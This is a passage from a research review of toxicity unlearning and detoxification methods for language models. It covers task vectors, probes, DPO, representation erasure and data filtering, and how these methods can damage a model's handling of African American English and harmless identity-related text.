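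This 2022 experiment on GPT-2 Large is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows a weakness in the usual test for side effects, perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%, but perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.6. A small change in perplexity after subtraction is therefore weak evidence that subtraction did no harm.

The task vector also contains whatever else sets these comments apart from the model's original training text, such as informal spelling or frequent use of "you". *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) tries to subtract only the harmful part. It trains small add-on modules instead of the whole model, treats what a toxic module shares with a well-behaved "expert" module as general ability, and subtracts the rest. The toxic module is trained on Civil Comments paired with instructions that ChatGPT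 wrote, and Detoxify grades the result. If harmless AAE occurs only in the toxic module's data, the method may still treat it as part of the harm. Xie and colleagues found this way of splitting the modules unstable in all their tasks.

In their own method, they repeat the subtraction in smaller steps and use forget data that the model writes itself. Starting from the original weights $\Phi_0$, they alternate between modules trained on retained text and modules trained on toxic text:

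$$\Phi^{(t)} = \Phi_0 - \mu_0\,\Delta\Phi^{(0)}_{\text{forget}} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\lambda_i\,\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{\text{retain}} - \mu_i\,\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{\text{forget}}\right).$$

The steps for toxicity, with Perspective's worst score per prompt averaged over the hardest prompts, were as follows:

| Step | Toxicity score | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.73 | 7.2 |
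| Subtract 3 × forget module | 0.34 | 7.8 |
| Add 0.3 × retain module | 0.47 | 6.9 |
| Subtract 0.2 × new forget module | 0.30 | 7.6 |

Adding the retain module brought back about a third of the toxicity that the first step had removed, as one would expect if the retained text partly overlaps the forget set.

The self-generated data did less damage than public data. With toxicity scores matched at about 0.33, perplexity was 7.8 for text that the model wrote from RealToxicityPrompts prompts and 10.4 for the original texts in that collection. Self-generated data could either reduce label errors or add to them. The search for good instructions produced wordings such as "generate a response that is toxic and insulting", which are unlikely to yield many sentences like "I am a gay man". But because the search selects for high toxicity scores, it also favours any harmless wording that the scorer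 overrates. The published algorithm then puts all responses to the winning instruction into the forget set without checking each one.

### Toxic vectors and preference training

As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe on the last layer's activations in GPT-2 Medium to separate toxic from non-toxic Jigsaw comments. The probe classified 94% of the validation comments correctly, and its weights give a direction $W$ for toxicity. They then searched the model's weights for vectors that point in nearly the same direction as $W$. Each vector makes certain words more likely when it is active. One promotes swear words and "garbage", and another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

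Lee and colleagues also reduced 128 of these vectors to their main components. The words most strongly tied to the third component include "sex", "breasts" and "girlfriends". They note that this component is gendered and attribute that to the dataset and the model. So part of what a Jigsaw-trained probe identifies as toxicity is vocabulary about women and their bodies, some of which is ordinary in a conversation about health or relationships.

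The simplest way to use the probe is to subtract $\alpha W$ from the last layer's activations while the model writes. Let $e_w$ be the vector that the model uses to score the word $w$. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the new probability is

$$p'(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{-\alpha\, e_w \cdot W}.$$

The factor is the same in every context, so an error in the probe affects all text. If $\alpha\, e_w \cdot W$ is 0.7 for a word, subtracting $W$ halves its odds against a word with a value of zero, in a wedding announcement as much as in an insult. The words that Lee and colleagues list as most aligned with $W$ are nearly all obscenities, so identity words are at least not among the worst affected. Subtracting $W$ cut the average toxicity score on the hardest prompts from 0.45 to 0.25.

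They compared this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one not. For a prompt $x$ with a non-toxic continuation $y_+$ and a toxic one $y_-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right),$$

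where $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the comparison. They made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the non-toxic continuations unaided, and for the toxic ones PPLM steered it with the Jigsaw-trained probe. Mistakes in Jigsaw's labels can therefore enter the probe, then the pairs and finally the model. Perspective graded the result.

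DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.21 but hardly changed the toxic vectors. Many small changes in earlier layers kept the model's activations out of the region where those vectors switch on. When Lee and colleagues enlarged that region by multiplying seven other vectors by ten, the score returned to 0.46. If DPO suppresses harmless talk by mistake, the model may likewise still be able to produce it.

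### Probes at several layers

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau try to weaken the toxicity directions themselves. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, they train a separate probe at each of nine layers, because the directions differ a lot between layers. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{toxic}}}\left[\sum_{i \in I}\left(h_i(x) \cdot w_i\right)^2\right],$$

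where $h_i(x)$ is the activation at layer $i$ for the last token of the text and $w_i$ is that layer's probe direction. The loss is zero when the activations contain nothing along the probe directions. A retain loss, with weight $\alpha$, keeps the activations for Wikipedia text close to the original model's. They had first tried RMU, a method for removing dangerous knowledge that pushes activations towards a random direction. It reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for the new loss.

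To sum up each result, they multiply the share of non-toxicity by the accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, after correcting the accuracy for guessing. With toxicity $T$ and accuracy $R$, the score is

$$S = (1 - T)\cdot\frac{R - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

| Model | $S$ before | $S$ after | Final $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.43 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 78 |
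| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.45 | 5.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Only Llama improved much. The paper also counts Mistral among the strongest gains, but Mistral's score rose by just 0.02, which suggests that it lost some general knowledge along with the toxicity. An exam in standard English and a retain set of Wikipedia articles don't test how the model handles dialect.

This method uses labels in the forget set, the probes and the grader. The forget set is the toxic half of ParaDetox, whose sentences come from Jigsaw, Reddit and Twitter, according to *GPT-DETOX* (2024). The probes and the grader both rely on newer labels, which Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) collected from six computer science and data science students in *Something Just Like TRuST*. Because the probes and the grader share these labels, a labeling error may not show up in the toxicity score.

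The students labelled 11,498 posts from existing collections, and their agreement score was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. They marked 75% of the posts about Black people as toxic, 50% of those about LGBTQ+ people, 33% of those about Native Americans and 38% of those with no target group. The odds of a toxic label are nearly five times as high for posts about Black people as for posts with no target group. Most of these labels may well be correct, but sampling bias alone could lead a probe to treat any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity.

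Unlike gradient ascent, the squared loss gives some protection against isolated labelling errors. Its gradient with respect to an activation $h$ is $2(h \cdot w)\,w$, which is close to zero if the probe gives the text a toxicity score near zero. A comment wrongly labelled toxic in ParaDetox therefore does little harm unless the probe also scores it as toxic.

Mistakes in the probe are more serious. Suppose $t$ and $g$ are orthogonal unit vectors, where $t$ is a pure toxicity direction and $g$ is a direction for "this text is about Black people". A probe trained on skewed labels might learn $w = 0.8t + 0.6g$. If an attack on no particular group has activation $3t$ and a harmless sentence about Black people has activation $4g$, the probe gives both a reading of 2.4. If both are in the forget set, the loss treats them alike.

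If training removes exactly the part of the activations along $w$, the harmless sentence's activation goes from $4g$ to $2.56g - 1.92t$, so it loses 36% of its group signal. In general, the share lost is the squared cosine of the angle between $w$ and $g$. A cosine of 0.1 removes 1% of the signal, and 0.5 removes 25%.

Some models may not have a single clean direction. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports a failed attempt to find one with ToxiGen. Removing one candidate direction made the output unintelligible. Removing another stopped the model from refusing outright, but it still didn't write toxic text.

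### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, train a small classifier alongside the language model. The classifier tries to tell from the activations at each token whether the token belongs to a toxic or a non-toxic continuation. The language model trains to make this impossible, while staying close to its original predictions on the non-toxic text. The objective for the language model is

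$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$ is the small classifier's loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ measures how far the predictions on non-toxic text have moved.

Lee and colleagues made the training pairs with their Jigsaw-trained probe. Every token in a toxic continuation counts as toxic, including "the" and "people". This does little harm for words that are equally common in toxic and non-toxic continuations. But the non-toxic ones are GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences, so they probably contain almost no dialect, slang or first-person talk about identity. If such language occurs mainly in the toxic continuations, the small classifier can use it to tell the two apart, and the language model then learns to erase it.

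The measured changes were narrower than this argument might suggest. In an example that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues plot, their method changed the activations almost only at the toxic words, whereas DPO made smaller changes throughout the text. On GPT-2 Small, the average Perspective toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.51 to 0.19, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles stayed at about 28. But the plotted text is toxic, so it doesn't show how the model treats a harmless sentence in AAE.

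The method is also hard to reverse. Retraining GPT-2 Medium on ten toxic examples raised its toxicity score from 0.21 to 0.29 after this method, and from 0.22 to 0.36 after DPO. This is an advantage if the labels are right, but if they are wrong, the harmless language that the method removed may also be harder to restore. According to the paper's impact statement, the effects depend on "whose preferences are being optimized". In this experiment, those are largely the preferences of Jigsaw's raters.

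### Do group and toxicity signals overlap?

The damage from a probe depends on how far the directions for toxicity and for social groups overlap inside real models. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) identify directions for social groups, which are half of what is needed to measure that overlap. They trained probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to tell which of four groups a ToxiGen sentence is about: Asian, Black, Latino or Native American people. The probes were right about 75% of the time. They then found the neurons that write most strongly in each group's direction and listed the words each neuron promotes.

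Many of these neurons promote both neutral and offensive words. One in Mistral promotes "Black" and "African" together with "Negro", so an edit that turns it down to suppress the offensive word would also make the two neutral ones less likely. Neurons linked to Native Americans promote "colonial" in all three models. In clinical notes, a Qwen neuron linked to Black patients promotes "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation", and turning it down could make it harder for the model to discuss racism.

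But group information is spread over many neurons, so editing a few of them would probably leave much of it in place. Hu and colleagues tested this on the clinical notes for which a model had guessed the patient's race wrongly. Reversing the neurons tied to explicit race labels removed the main type of error in all three models, but some errors remained when they reversed the neurons tied to indirect cues, such as the patient's country or language.

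Hu and colleagues did not compare their group directions with a toxicity direction, so the size of the overlap is unknown. The multi-layer method uses models from the same three families, and once both probes exist for the same layer of the same model, the comparison takes only one dot product per group. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016. A value of 0.1 would thus be clear evidence of overlap but would do little harm, while a value of 0.5 would be alarming.

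The evidence so far is indirect. Lee and colleagues found a gendered component, which shows some overlap for women in GPT-2. Lu and colleagues observed a spread from gender to race and religion, which suggests that the directions for different groups overlap.

### What the papers tested

None of the table's papers on models that generate text report, in their main results, how well the model handles harmless dialect or harmless talk about identity after unlearning. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, in the last row, does test harmless sentences about identity, but with a classifier. It first trains the classifier to treat all sentences about LGBTQ groups as normal, then corrects this for the toxic ones and checks whether the classifier is still accurate on the harmless ones.

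| Method | Source of labels | Retain data | Tested on harmless dialect or identity text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on single words (Lu and colleagues) | A hate speech collection, with words picked by GPT-4 | None | No, only on preference for stereotypes |
| Task vector (Ilharco and colleagues) | Civil Comments raters | None | No |
| Partial subtraction (*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*) | Civil Comments raters | An "expert" module | No |
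| Self-generated forget data (Xie and colleagues) | An automatic toxicity scorer | A separate retain set | No |
| Toxic vectors and DPO (Lee and colleagues) | Jigsaw raters, through a probe | For DPO, GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences | No |
| Probes at several layers (*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*) | ParaDetox, and six students for the probes | Wikipedia articles | No |
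| Representation erasure (Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues) | Jigsaw raters, through the same probe as for DPO | The same continuations as for DPO | No |
| Split retain set (*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*) | ToxiGen | Harmless sentences about LGBTQ groups, and all other sentences | Yes, on identity, but in a classifier |

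## What detoxified and unlearned models have been shown to lose

Most of the evidence on what models lose comes from related methods rather than unlearning itself. Some steer a trained model away from toxic text, and others filter its training data. The two main studies date from 2021 and used models far smaller than today's, but both measured the losses by group.

### GPT-2 on matched tweets

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 Medium with four techniques, all based on labels from Civil Comments:

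- Further training on non-toxic comments, meant to make the model forget toxic language.
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes.
- GeDi, which adjusts the model's probabilities with the help of a second, smaller language model.
- Output filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

Of the four methods, only further training changes GPT-2's weights, so it is the closest to unlearning. But it trains only on harmless comments, whereas gradient ascent pushes the model away from toxic ones.

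To test dialect, Xu and colleagues used tweets in African American English paired with versions in standard English, and separated out the toxic pairs with Perspective. To test identity words, they collected tweets containing words such as "lesbian", "transgender" or "Muslim", dropped those that Perspective flagged, and kept 1,000 of the rest.

PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in standard English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets with identity words. This means that the average probability the model gave to each token (a geometric mean) fell by about half in the first group and about three-quarters in the second. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on the AAE tweets. Perspective had classified all these tweets as non-toxic, so PPLM made the model worse at predicting text that an automatic labeller would probably have kept out of a forget set.

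GeDi produced the most extreme figure. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on the AAE tweets was about three times its perplexity on the standard English versions. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, this ratio rose to almost 400. The strength $\omega$ is an exponent. If $q(w)$ is the second model's estimate that the text is still non-toxic after the word $w$, the new probability of the word is

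$$p'(w) \propto p(w)\,q(w)^{\omega}.$$

If $q$ is half as large for one word as for another, the first word's odds relative to the second fall by 19% at $\omega = 0.3$, the setting in the main comparison, and by a factor of about a billion at GeDi's default of 30. A small misjudgement of AAE words can therefore have an enormous effect at the default, where Xu and colleagues report nearly infinite perplexities. The ratio of 400 is good evidence that stronger detoxification widens the gap, but it doesn't predict the loss in a usable system.

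Xu and colleagues also had crowd workers judge the models' writing. The models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each variety, and three workers compared each detoxified model's continuation with one by the original GPT-2. All four techniques reduced toxicity, and all except further training made the text less fluent. Quality was lower on AAE prompts by every measure, and relevance to the prompt suffered most. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance half as often on AAE prompts as on standard English ones. In one example, given an AAE tweet about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, GeDi continued with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". It continued the standard English version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear", which does follow from the prompt.

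These ratings are independent evidence for the perplexity results, but 50 prompts per variety is a small sample, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether the raters knew AAE.

Xu and colleagues offer another possible explanation. They trained the techniques on news comments and tested them on tweets, and they think this change of source caused part of the rise in perplexity. The standard English tweets also came from the new source, so the 2.1-fold rise already includes some of this effect. But AAE is presumably rarer in news comments than standard English is, so the change could have raised perplexity more for AAE even if every label had been correct. This explanation is weaker for identity words, which people often use in news comments.

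Xu and colleagues found that detoxification did more damage to some groups' language. They blame the labels, since annotation bias and sampling bias both link African American English and identity words to toxicity. But they did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from label errors.

### Filtered training data

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, avoids the change from comments to tweets. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on C4, a collection of web pages, then trained new versions without the pages that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages.

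The strictest filter had its largest effect on the text it targeted. On pages that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more, the model's loss per token rose by 0.90, making perplexity about 2.5 times as high. On pages scored below 0.1, loss rose by 0.17, raising perplexity by 19%. Even this smaller rise is considerable, because the filtered model predicted web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

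Welbl and colleagues then measured the loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for actresses, creating a gap that the original model didn't have. Among four American ethnic groups, the unfiltered model did best on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), but filtering raised the loss most on these sentences.

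The dialect comparison used 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The unfiltered model was already worse on AAE, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. The tweets were not matched pairs, and some were toxic. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the standard English tweets. Since filtering raises loss most on text that Perspective flags, loss would rise somewhat more on the AAE tweets even if filtering affected harmless tweets in both varieties equally.

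This problem doesn't affect Xu and colleagues' matched tweets, and the change of source doesn't affect Welbl and colleagues' models. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that detoxification with these labels hurts AAE more than standard English.

AAE speakers also benefited, however. Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts and measured how toxic the continuations were.

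| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | Standard English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one toxic continuation, by Perspective | Unfiltered | 72% | 59% |
| | Strictest filter | 22% | 14% |
| Average toxicity from 0 to 1, by human raters | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the filtered model's continuations as more toxic for AAE prompts, but the human raters found no gap. They judged only 100 continuations for each model and variety. Given the published standard errors, neither fall in human-rated toxicity is statistically significant on its own, though the two together probably are. The best estimate is that the filtered model produces less abuse in response to a person writing in AAE, and is also worse at predicting what that person would write.

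Some of the words that a model stops writing are no loss. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't write reclaimed slurs, even if members of a group can safely use them, because the model has no identity. They accept that this would be wrong for some applications. A novelist, for instance, might want a character to use one. The argument also doesn't apply to reading, since a model that can't tell a friendly use of a slur from a hostile one will misunderstand the people who use it.

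The filtered model could still write about gay people. Of its continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. The share of flagged continuations with "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. As abuse becomes rarer, text mentioning these groups makes up more of what Perspective flags. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear. If a developer kept filtering until the score approached zero, much of the last text removed would be harmless text about gay people and Muslims.

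### What perplexity says about usefulness

Xu and colleagues infer from the higher perplexity that detoxified models would also have trouble interpreting AAE, so its speakers would have to switch to standard English. This inference is plausible but goes beyond what they measured, because a model can assign a low probability to "iont" and still interpret it correctly as "I don't".

The damage to Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model looked smaller in human ratings than in perplexity, and larger on LAMBADA, a test of whether a model can use information from far back in a passage. On a scale where 1 is best, human raters gave the filtered model's text 0.97 for comprehensibility and 0.90 for consistency with the prompt, compared with 0.98 and 0.92 for the unfiltered model's. The grammar scores were the same. On LAMBADA, the filtered model's accuracy was 34.9%, compared with 50.1%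 for the unfiltered model. An unfiltered model a third of the size, which predicted web text about as well as the filtered one, got 41.9%. None of these three comparisons was broken down by dialect or group.

Perplexity can also miss a large loss altogether. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that checks finished texts. Suppose a model writes a text $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and the filter accepts it with probability $c(x)$, which is never below some small $\epsilon$. If the filter rejects the text, the model tries again. The final probability of the text is

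$$p_c(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z} \ge \epsilon\, p(x),$$

where $Z$ is the average acceptance rate, which is at most 1. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log \epsilon.$$

If a filter accepts only one in 100 million texts about actresses, the per-token loss on a 100-token text about an actress rises by at most 0.18, or 20% in perplexity. For a 500-token text, the limit is 4%. The system would almost never write about actresses, but judging by perplexity, little would seem to have changed. The increase is small because the filter makes one decision per text, and perplexity averages the effect of that decision over all the tokens.

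A large rise for one group's text is therefore good evidence of damage, but a small rise isn't evidence that the model was undamaged. Welbl and colleagues recommend the same caution for models trained on filtered data.

Perplexity on a general collection of text is even less informative. Suppose that 0.5% of the tokens in a test set are in sentences about gay people, and that perplexity on those sentences rises 4.3-fold, as it did for identity words with PPLM. If nothing else changes, overall perplexity rises only from 16.4 to 16.5. This rise of 0.1 is smaller than the rise of 0.5 that Ilharco and colleagues measured after subtracting their task vector. A developer can't tell from the overall figure whether the model got slightly worse everywhere or much worse on a few sentences.

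### Damage without label errors

Unlearning toxic text can damage a model's handling of harmless text in two ways. **Label-error damage** occurs because the forget set includes harmless texts that the classifier mislabelled as toxic. **Resemblance damage** occurs because correctly labelled abuse shares words, subject or grammar with harmless text.

The two can be separated with two unlearning runs. Let $F$ be the forget set that a developer would really use, and let $F^*$ be the same set without the harmless texts. If $D$ is the rise in loss on harmless text about a group, then

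$$D(F) = \underbrace{D(F^*)}_{\text{resemblance}} + \underbrace{D(F) - D(F^*)}_{\text{label errors}}.$$

A fair comparison requires both runs to reduce abuse by the same amount. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Welbl and colleagues made this comparison, so their results mix damage that better labels would have prevented with damage that would have occurred anyway.

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng and colleagues, March 2026) shows how much unlearning toxic sentences can damage a model's handling of harmless ones that resemble them. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, to label every ToxiGen sentence about LGBTQ groups as normal. They then used unlearning to correct that label for the toxic sentences, which formed the forget set. By ToxiGen's labels, the forget set contained no harmless sentences, so label errors can't explain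 the damage to harmless ones.

The table shows results on sentences that Cheng and colleagues kept out of training. A good method scores low in the first results column and high in the other two.

| Method | Toxic LGBTQ sentences still called normal | Harmless LGBTQ sentences classified correctly | Other sentences classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78% | 95% | 86% |
| Further training on retained data | 48% | 92% | 85% |
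| Gradient ascent | 44% | 67% | 76% |
| DELETE | 40% | 65% | 76% |
| SalUn | 12% | 58% | 81% |
| GDR | 20% | 84% | 86% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 14% | 86% | 85% |

SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set, corrected most of the toxic sentences, but it also raised the share of harmless sentences that the classifier labeled toxic from 5% to 42%. Gradient ascent did badly on both measures. Cheng and colleagues' method, which repairs the damage to similar sentences in a second stage, did much better, as did GDR, an earlier method that adjusts gradients when forgetting and retaining conflict.

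This loss would have looked much smaller in an average over the whole retain set. ToxiGen covers 13 groups, and about half of its sentences are harmless. If all groups are equally common, harmless LGBTQ sentences make up about 4% of the retained sentences. SalUn's accuracy would then have fallen by about 6 points on the whole retain set, compared with 38 points on the harmless LGBTQ sentences.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a classifier from scratch without the forget set. On the training sentences, it classified only 9% of the toxic LGBTQ sentences as normal and 94% of the harmless ones correctly. A model can therefore learn from the retained data to tell the two apart, and most of the damage came from the shortcuts that unlearning methods use to avoid retraining.

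The percentages don't carry over to a model that generates text. The classifier chooses between only two labels. Cheng and colleagues had taught it to treat the group as a sign that a sentence was normal, so undoing this for toxic sentences also affected harmless ones with the same sign. A generative model chooses among many thousands of possible tokens and may keep the two kinds of sentence further apart.

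The same pattern appeared when Cheng and colleagues removed aquarium fish from an image classifier. Gradient ascent cut its accuracy on other fish from 80% to 59%, but on all other images only from 85% to 81%. With DELETE, accuracy on other fish fell to 3%. Damage to content that resembles what was removed is therefore a general problem of unlearning, and developers can expect some of it even with perfect toxicity labels.

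### Losing the ability to recognise abuse

Removing real abuse can also harm the people it targets, because models learn to recognise abuse from examples of it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. They then trained each model further to identify toxic text and tested it on four sets: Social Bias Frames, a collection of posts labelled for offensiveness; ToxiGen; and two rounds of DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult hate speech examples. The table gives the results for ToxiGen and DynaHate's round 4.

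| Training data | Share of pages kept | Recognising toxicity, DynaHate round 4 | Recognising toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxic output on toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the least toxic pages | 92% | 85.7 | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| All pages | 100% | 84.2 | 91.1 | 84.6 |
| Perspective cut-off 0.9 | 95% | 83.9 | 90.6 | 81.1 |
| Perspective cut-off 0.5 | 76% | 81.9 | 90.5 | 65.2 |
| Perspective cut-off 0.3 | 61% | 75.6 | 90.2 | 55.0 |

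Stricter filters made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. The loss was small on ToxiGen and nearly nine points on the difficult examples. It remained even though every model had the same further training on labelled examples of abuse. The strictest filter lowered scores by an average of 5.2% across the four tests, and the corresponding loss on the Pile, another large text collection, was 2.7%.

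Some of the decline may come from having less training data, since the strictest filter removed 39% of the pages and models usually get worse with less data. But Longpre and colleagues have evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. When they instead removed pages that a classifier rated as low in quality, the models got better at recognising toxicity, even with only 46% of the pages left. The best model in the table was trained without the least toxic pages, so which pages a filter removes clearly matters.

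Welbl and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. They trained a toxicity classifier on their models' internal activations. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the toxic texts it finds with how often the texts it flags are toxic, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the most strictly filtered model.

The practical effect on people who face abuse has to be inferred. A forum moderated by such a model would miss more of the carefully worded attacks. An assistant with the same weakness might not recognize why a message upset someone who asks for help with it. Longpre and colleagues didn't report results by target group or dialect, so it isn't clear who would be harmed most.

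Unlearning may affect a model's ability to recognise abuse differently from filtering, depending on the method. Direct preference optimization left the toxic vectors in GPT-2 almost unchanged, so a model trained that way can probably still recognise abuse. If the erasure method of Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues succeeds, it removes information that the model could have used to recognise abuse. Their tests measure how much toxic text the models write and how well the models predict and continue Wikipedia articles, but not whether the models still recognise toxic text.

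### Generative models in 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have measured how well a generative model handles AAE before and after toxicity unlearning. Mohanty and colleagues come slightly closer than most, because they show how models continue three prompts that invite stigmatizing answers, including one that begins "When you see a woman". A model they trained on Jigsaw's comments gave stereotyped, evasive or harmful continuations, while the original model's continuations were mostly safe. The prompts test whether unlearning removes prejudice rather than whether the model can still talk usefully about women, and three are too few to measure either.

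Some evidence of resemblance damage comes from a generative model that unlearned Harry Potter rather than toxicity. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares the model before and after unlearning, using prompts from BOLD, the collection of Wikipedia sentences that Welbl and colleagues had used to measure losses by group. The unlearned model more often gave vague or incomplete answers about real people and things, or assigned them the wrong roles. The effect was mild, and the clearest difference between the two models' answers had an AUC of 0.644, where 0.5 is chance. On two other sets of prompts, which were not about named people or things, the method found almost no differences. This fits the idea that damage is concentrated in text that resembles the target.

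Other studies suggest that dialect and toxicity are still linked in newer models. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) added small amounts of toxic data to the training of LLaMA models. The models' answers became significantly more toxic for AAE input but hardly changed for standard English input. The effect was stronger in larger models. Unlearning does the reverse, so it might also change a model's behaviour more for AAE than for standard English. That could benefit AAE speakers more, harm them more, or both, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test this.

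Safety measures don't always make the treatment of dialect worse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safeguards. On questions in AAE, the uncensored version's explanations scored 11% higher on a standard readability measure. The paper suggests that safeguards may reduce how much a model adjusts its style to the user's dialect. But this comparison used only AAE questions, so the uncensored version may simply write more plainly for everyone. Removing safeguards is also not the reverse of unlearning toxic text.

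*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides a suitable dialect test, which checks whether a model prefers to continue a text in AAE or in standard English. Six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters preferred standard English even when the preceding text was in AAE. This preference was strongest for grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody". Because these models already favour standard English, a developer has to run the test before and after unlearning to find out whether unlearning strengthened the preference.

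## What content moderation shows about the same labels

Jigsaw and other companies built toxicity classifiers for content moderation, to help screen and remove online posts. Moderation therefore provides the longest record of how such classifiers affect real people. The New York Times and Vox Media have used Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Researchers can send these services any text and record the scores, so the classifiers' errors are much easier to study than damage inside a language model.

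### An audit of five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five services that websites use to screen text, with more than five million queries. (Hartmann also led the 2026 review of papers on Perspective.) The study used four collections of labelled text, including Civil Comments, ToxiGen and HateXplain, which consists of short and mostly explicit posts. The table gives the share of harmless texts that each service flagged, followed by the share of hateful or toxic texts that it missed.

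| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 7% / 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 6% / 54% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 1% / 75% |

(The published miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 33%, but this doesn't fit the published accuracy, which implies the 54% in the table.)

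Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw released, in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 in Jigsaw's documentation. On the other three collections, its AUC was between 0.70 and 0.83. A developer who validates a labeller on Jigsaw's data may therefore overestimate how well it performs on other data.

The errors would spoil a forget set differently depending on the text. Suppose a developer uses Perspective to sort 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts. At the HateXplain rates, the forget set would contain 794 hateful texts and 423 harmless ones, so 35% of it would be harmless. At the ToxiGen rates, it would contain 246 hateful texts and 12 harmless ones, but the other 754 hateful texts would make up 43% of the retain set. ToxiGen's hate is mostly implicit, relying on stereotypes and insinuation with few slurs or swear words. An unlearning method would then protect the model's ability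 to write implicit hate.

The services' accuracy also varied with the group being discussed. On Civil Comments, four of the five were worst at telling toxic from harmless text when it concerned Black or LGBTQ+ people, while Google's was worst when it concerned disabled people. On ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

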